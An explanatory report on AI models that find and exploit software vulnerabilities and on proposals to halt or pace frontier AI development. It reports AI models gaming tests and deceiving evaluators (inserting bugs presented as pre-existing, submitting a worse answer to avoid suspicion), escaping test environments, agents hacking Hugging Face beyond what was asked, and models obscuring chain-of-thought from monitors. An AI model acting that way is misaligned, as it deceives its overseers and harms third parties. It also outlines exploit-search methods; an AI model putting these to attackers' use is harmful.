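# AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and the case for halting or slowing AI development

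## What AI systems can find in software, and what a brake would stop

Some AI models can now search a program's code, find flaws that its makers never noticed, and write working attacks that use them. This ability became a public issue on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic gave access only to selected firms and software maintainers, an arrangement it named Project Glasswing. Companies can use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own products, but criminals could use it to break in through the same flaws. Governments, companies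 and researchers have since disagreed about whether this is a reason to halt AI development, to slow it, to restrict who may use the strongest models, or to carry on.

### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix for it exists.

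Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers on the internet send each other data in numbered pieces. The receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in those reports. Its code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, so an attacker could send a starting number roughly 2^31 away from any real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare two 32-bit numbers overflows, and OpenBSD treats the starting number as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. It then deletes the only entry in the list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. An attacker could crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network, as often as they liked.

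Someone who finds a flaw normally builds an exploit, if only to prove that the flaw is real, and then reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, a step called disclosure. The maintainers write a patch, a repair that protects users only once they install it. Anthropic allows at most 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. Each published flaw has a standard identifier, a date and a severity rating, and other catalogues show whether attackers later used it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to study the firms that received Mythos Preview.

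Attackers also read published reports of software flaws. A flaw that is public but still unpatched on many machines is called an N-day, and the time before users install the patch is the patch gap. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows attackers where to look. The gap can last for years. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that operators of power plants and water systems have often left them without updates, because a change in one part can cause failures in others.

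Until disclosure, an attacker and a defender do the same work. Both read the same code and look for a reproducible way to trigger the flaw, the defender to repair it and the attacker to get in. Once they have found one, the attacker can use it that day, while the defender has to wait for a patch and then for every user to install it. Mosk adds that finding a flaw helps the defender only if attackers would otherwise have found it themselves.

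### How Mythos Preview searches a program

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple set-up. They put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and start the model there with a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, and runs it to test them, adding debugging code where that helps. It repeats these steps as needed, then either reports that it found nothing or produces a bug report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce the bug.

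Many copies of the model would tend to find the same bug repeatedly, so the researchers first have it rate how likely each file is to hold a flaw, from 1 for a file of fixed constants to 5 for one that parses raw data from the internet. Separate copies then search separate files, starting with the highest-rated, and a last copy checks whether each reported flaw is real and matters to more than a handful of users. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found the 27-year-old bug along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

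Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. However, the team looked mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm those without false alarms. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the logic of a login page.

The larger change was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding them, but in several hundred attempts it turned the flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find flaws that would let an outsider run code on a machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. But Mythos Preview could not build a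 working exploit for a flaw it found in one virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart.

Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose. Carlini and colleagues write that the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot inspect the training, but a rival company's general-purpose model showed nearly the same ability within a month, which fits their account. If the account is right, there is no separate hacking component that a developer could leave out.

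### What outside testers measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

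Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text), and performance was still rising at that limit.

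The network had no active defenders, however, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never properly tried the industrial part. About a month later, a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

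OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published in early May. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in one more run out of ten, which is too small a difference to rank GPT-5.5 below it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on expert exercises, 71.4% to 68.6%.

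The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clearer gap with a harder test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The test therefore measures skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the engine to running code of the attacker's choice. The table shows these scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), next to those on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw access to it.

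| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were the best publicly available models at the time. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the scores measure what the models can do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face. Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench by far more than the margins of error. On CTF-Archive the top two models swap places, but the gap between them is not much larger than the margins of error. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, judged Mythos Preview a big jump in exploiting flaws. It attributes some of the early doubt about the model to tests on which both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5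 scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The security firm XBOW found in tests that Mythos Preview performed best when it could read source code, The Decoder reports. But many flaws arise only from how a running system is configured, and for finding those, access to the system often matters more than access to the code.

### The models of autumn 2026

These results aged quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

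On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, which had stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers planted no route to compromise, so a model had to find a way in that nobody had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models did so in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These results should be discounted somewhat because AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2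 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

A test on real products gave similar results but showed the models' limits more clearly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The newer model also found zero-days in several targets, including a widely deployed database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and its difficulty labels are a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. But neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into any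 fully hardened target.

Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is better than its predecessor at finding flaws in the company's own tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Open-weight models are improving too. In August, CAISI and AISI rated one of them, Kimi K3, above GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits.

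### What a brake can act on

An emergency brake is any prepared way to stop or slow the training, internal use or release of AI models when a danger appears. Different brakes would stop very different things.

Training is the earliest point at which a brake could apply. A halt stops the training of more capable models, while pacing lets it continue but slows the rate at which capabilities improve. Neither makes existing models less capable. Because Mythos Preview's skill came from general training, a brake on training would have to apply to general training, and it would hold back the next model's ability to repair software as well as its ability to attack it.

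A developer can also use a finished model long before anyone outside the company hears of it. Carlini and colleagues had searched for flaws with Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement, and by then had found thousands of serious ones, over 99% of them unpatched. A rule that applied only at public release would not have restricted this work. It also would not restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems inside a company do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

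Holding back a public release keeps a model from most attackers, provided nobody steals it or builds one as capable. A company can withdraw a model it released if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Users would hardly need to do so with GLM-5.2, which never refused on ten exploit-building tasks.

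Restricted access is a middle option between full release and no release, in which a company offers a model only to approved users while development continues. The company can also add safeguards, which are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. For the preceding version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that every user may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the safeguards block riskier work that is closer to an attack, along with some harmless work.

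An operator can also stop a single running system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a monitoring system at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has built a switch that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account. Such a switch may interrupt an attack in progress, but it doesn't prevent the next one, and strong systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many machines.

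Any of these brakes can be temporary or permanent. A temporary one needs a trigger (the finding or event that starts it) and an exit condition (what someone must show before it ends). In practice, a restriction can be permanent for one model but temporary for the ability it has. Anthropic stated in April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but by September, five months later, it was offering the public, behind safeguards, a model with stronger cyber abilities than any it had released before.

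Anthropic also acted alone, and GPT-5.5 came close on AISI's simulated network within weeks. A coordinated brake, in which several companies or countries stop together, would avoid that problem, but each would have to know that the others had really stopped. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. It said that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

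The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for anyone deciding on such measures: acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. People have responded in four ways. Advocates of a halt want developers to stop training more capable models, either permanently or until someone can show that the next one is safe, because models keep developing dangerous abilities that nobody planned. Advocates of pacing would let development continue more slowly, and want governments and companies to build brakes before they need them, with agreed conditions for applying and lifting them. Advocates of restricted access would continue development but give the strongest models to defenders first, so that they can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Opponents of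 brakes reply that a halt would mainly restrain those who comply, delay tools that repair software, and leave flaws for a less careful rival to find.

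## The case for halting frontier development

People were asking companies to stop training stronger models three years before Mythos Preview. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. Some company heads have since said they would welcome a slowdown if everyone joined it. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, collects several such statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies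 were pausing too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did.

Today's advocates have dropped the six-month limit. The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause with no fixed end. In the week Mythos Preview was announced, it argued against the model in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, had argued a year earlier that a worldwide halt was the most credible way to avoid human extinction (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause in November 2026.

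Put together from what these people have written and said, the argument runs like this:

1. Mythos Preview gained a dangerous ability that Anthropic had not trained it to have.
2. The next model may gain a worse one, and its developer may be no better at predicting it.
3. Thieves can steal a trained model and rivals can build their own, so the danger begins once a model exists, even if its developer never releases it.
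4. Nobody can yet show that such models are safe.
5. Developers should therefore stop training more capable models until somebody can.

### An ability nobody aimed for

Anthropic's own account supports the claim that it did not train Mythos Preview to break into computers. But the company's previous model could already find flaws, and anyone following AISI's estimates of cyber progress would have expected the next one to be better at hacking. They would not have expected such a large jump in working Firefox exploits. So there is good evidence that developers cannot predict how strong an ability will become, but much weaker evidence that new kinds of ability arrive without warning.

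Anthropic also discovered the ability before it released the model, which looks like a success for testing. PauseAI concedes that a large disaster may not be imminent while the model is kept from the public. It objects that a private company made such a disaster possible at all, with no outside regulation and no democratic say. This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if Anthropic's tests were perfect.

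### What the next model might do

PauseAI points out that AI systems write more than 90% of Anthropic's code. It expects Mythos Preview to help build a successor that arrives sooner and is harder to control. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, made the same point in Common Dreams some weeks after the announcement. He wrote that hacking "isn't the scariest thing about Mythos Preview" and that he worried more about its use to build the next model, and the one after that. Krueger had earlier co-authored a study based on interviews with 25 leading AI researchers. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies to reserve systems capable of it for internal use, where rules that apply only at public release would not cover them.

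These interviews record opinions and predate Mythos Preview, but there is now some measurement as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that each generation speeds up the next, though it doesn't show what the next generation will be able to do.

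The discovery of vulnerabilities supports the case for a halt only by analogy. Anthropic was training a model to write and reason about code, and finding flaws in code is close to that. Designing a pathogen and evading human control are much further from it. In security, the models of autumn 2026 were mostly better at what Mythos Preview could already do. Arguing for a halt because of engineered diseases requires evidence from biology, and arguing for one because of loss of control requires evidence about how models behave when they have the chance to disobey.

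### Theft, leaks and rivals

PauseAI cites a leak as evidence that Anthropic might lose control of Mythos Preview. Shortly before the announcement, the company accidentally released part of the source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant, and a post linking to it drew more than 29 million views. The leaked files were an ordinary program that calls a model. They did not include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run it. The leak is evidence of general carelessness, but it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

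PauseAI's claim about rivals was better supported. It warned in April that OpenAI had an unreleased model that might soon be comparable to Mythos Preview, and within a month GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Open-weight models have since developed similar but weaker abilities. So a dangerous ability spreads after one company develops it, mainly because other companies develop it too.

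A reader who replied to PauseAI's post argued that OpenAI and others would have built the same hacking ability a few months later. Anthropic may then have prevented a good deal of damage by getting there first and giving the model to defenders. If that is right, one company that stopped alone would have achieved little, and PauseAI's argument supports only a halt that covers every serious developer. Most advocates accept this. PauseAI wants a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. MIRI also wants an international agreement.

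### What it would take to show that a model is safe

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human interests, and everyone in this debate agrees that it is unsolved. PauseAI quotes Anthropic's safety report, in which the company wrote that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released. In one test, researchers asked the model to find vulnerabilities in a program, and it inserted bugs and presented them as already there. In another, it used access it had been given to look up the right answer, then submitted a slightly worse one to avoid suspicion. PauseAI also lists an escape from a test environment. Barnett and Scher make a stronger claim than these incidents can support. They regard loss of control as the default outcome of building AI far more capable than people, arguing that developers don't understand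 how these systems work and have no robust way to steer them.

This part of the argument depends very little on the discovery of vulnerabilities. When a model finds a flaw because a user asked it to, it has done what the user wanted. If the user is a criminal, the problem is the user. The planted bugs are evidence of misalignment, but planted errors in someone's accounts would be equally good evidence. MIRI made its case in May 2025, eleven months before Mythos Preview became publicly known, and the case would be about as strong without that model.

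The two dangers also call for different conditions for ending a pause, which advocates tend to conflate. Models that reliably did what their users intended would still write exploits for criminals, so solving alignment would not be enough to end a pause prompted by hacking. A developer would have to show something else, perhaps that its safeguards stop harmful requests and thieves cannot get the weights, or that defenders have repaired enough of the software that matters. PauseAI's demand for a pause until alignment is solved "and governance is in place" could include such conditions, but it doesn't specify them.

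Advocates also differ on the standard of proof for resuming development. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says development should resume once there is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build frontier models safely, but elsewhere says it should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". Experts could reach a consensus without a proof, and a proof may never be found. Barnett and Scher ask for "justified confidence" that progress can continue without catastrophic risk, and say this may take decades of research.

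Some safety research may require larger models, in which case a complete stop would make the exit condition impossible to meet. PauseAI's answer is to let a regulator approve particular training runs whose safety the developer can assure. That helps, but someone would then have to judge a model's safety before it exists, and according to step 2 of the argument, developers are bad at this.

### What a halt would leave in place

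Halting training would not fix any software vulnerabilities, including those that Mythos Preview found. Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and every open-weight model that anyone has downloaded would also still exist.

Hendrycks has the best reply to this, because his proposal wouldn't require companies to stop work. At the DealBook Summit in New York, he described an indefinite pause on only the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, would be exempt, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile, they would make those models more reliable, block the tricks used to get round safeguards, and help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before the panel. He said he used to favour narrow technical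 rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

Halting frontier development would give defenders time. They would keep their current tools while attackers stopped getting better ones, and the number of unpatched flaws that today's models can find should fall. How far it falls depends on how many machines receive patches, and PauseAI itself says that many embedded devices and industrial systems may never receive any.

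Attackers' abilities would also keep improving during a pause on training. PauseAI acknowledges that changes in how people run a model can improve it a great deal without a new large training run, and AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggest the same. A pause would therefore slow the growth of the threat but not stop it. It would also delay models that are better at fixing vulnerabilities. Whether a pause would help on balance depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better models, which the five steps don't establish.

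Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their own proposal is difficult to implement, slows the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". PauseAI accepts that a pause could come too early and forgo benefits, or last too long if all AI development became taboo, but thinks the chance of catastrophe is already high enough to outweigh these risks. The evidence on software flaws can't by itself support that judgement about probabilities.

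### Whether a training ban needs mass surveillance

On the same panel, Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He would be right if anyone could train a dangerous model on a home computer, because somebody would then have to monitor every computer.

At present nobody can verify that developers are complying with a halt. PauseAI proposes a pause on general models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years, to perform that many. To finish in a month, a developer would need roughly 10,000 of these chips in one place. PauseAI argues that such a site is hard to hide because it needs custom buildings and an immense amount of power, and that a few countries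 control the supply of the chips. An inspectorate could therefore track chip sales and visit large data centres. Barnett and Scher also look to controls on specialised chips, but they leave open which computers to monitor after a halt. Inspections would be intrusive for cloud companies and chip makers but would barely affect anyone else.

A limit of 10^25 operations on training runs becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. PauseAI cites an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. By then, the same run might fit in an inconspicuous building. Better algorithms add to the problem by letting a smaller run produce an equally capable model. To account for this, PauseAI's proposal also covers models of any size that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4,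 OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI also supports a pause on relevant hardware and algorithm research, but admits that software is harder to trace than chips.

Hodak's claim is wrong about a ban on the largest training runs today, but it becomes more plausible the longer a ban lasts and the more it covers. The objection applies especially to MIRI's proposal, because a halt that lasts decades would need the most monitoring. It applies less to Hendrycks, who asks only for a pause on the largest runs, although his pause is also indefinite.

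### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most ambitious US bill to halt frontier AI development. In announcing it three weeks earlier, Sanders's office cited OpenAI agents that had escaped from a safety exercise and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a separate bill to ban superintelligence is before the British Parliament.

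The American bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

It would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. This condition for ending the pause is very different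 from the one PauseAI and MIRI want, because Congress could meet it by hiring officials and publishing rules, whether or not anyone had learned how to make the models safe.

A less noticed part of the bill would probably have the largest effect. It bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. According to Reason, they include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

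The bill's hacking trait clearly covers exploiting vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether it covers finding them, since a model that only reads code and reports a flaw to the maintainer has not broken into anything. In practice, this distinction would exempt few frontier models, because the bill's criterion is what a system can do, and the models that are best at finding flaws can also exploit them. A bank that used Mythos Preview only to repair its own software would still have a system that could break into other people's software.

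Reason's main objection is that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' own press release stated that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, which are two of the listed traits. Reckless violations, as well as intentional ones, would carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of small systems, but the objection looks correct for frontier models. If so, the "temporary" pause would be temporary only for systems with none of the six traits, and defenders would lose the models that Hendrycks wants them to use for patching during a pause.

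The sponsors may have meant to let companies keep such models once they had removed the dangerous parts. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued with the announcement, would have the new agency supervise the removal of capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". But if the skill came from general training, a developer would have no separate component to remove. It could add safeguards, but the model would still have the ability, and the bill's test is based on ability. This problem doesn't weaken the general case for halting new training, which doesn't require a ban on possessing existing models.

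Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several critics who take the risks seriously do not support it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded before the full text was out. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he allowed that a temporary pause, even of several years, might be necessary, but thought that a permanent ban by one country went too far. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, rejected the whole idea because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families.

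The bill has not passed. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it when a new Congress meets in January 2027. By November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. He would first need to define the term, which the current bill uses only once and does not define.

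## The case for slowing down and preparing brakes in advance

Recursive self-improvement is also the main worry of people who want to slow AI development without stopping it. They expect AI systems to speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. They want work on brakes to start now because laws and inspection systems take too long to set up in an emergency. Several of them run the companies they want to slow down, and much of the criticism of their position is about this.

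### Anthropic's June report

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much AI research the company had already handed over to its models. In one of the company's routine tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

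People still chose the goals. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. A model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But on a second set of moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the report, concluded that models could not yet design their own successors, but might do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

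Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option itself if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. If it stopped alone, a rival would take the lead and little else would change. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause needs a trigger, an exit condition and someone to decide when each has been met, but they proposed none of these. Clark told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. That headline overstated Anthropic's position, since the company had asked only for the ability to pause.

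### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would not. Their one request was that the US government back international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

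They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the main signatories, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of employees based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Many of the most senior researchers had signed, although most employees had not. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

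Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI committed itself to very little, saying only that it believed AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more worried on a podcast that month, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

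### Pachocki's argument from monitoring

On 6 September Pachocki went further than the letter, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a technical reason for this that is not in the letter.

Developers train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but a more capable model ends up in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become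 better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

He therefore wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce those standards as a condition for further development. His case for slowing down is clearer than the letter's because it identifies what is falling behind. It would be more persuasive if OpenAI had not released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out.

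### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

Dario Amodei (2026) made his own call to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

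Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he does not predict that it will happen. Taken literally, "the entire internet" is hard to square with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. But a botnet can grow by hijacking the many machines that are badly protected, so a very large botnet is much more plausible than a complete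 takeover.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside inspectors such as staff from METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
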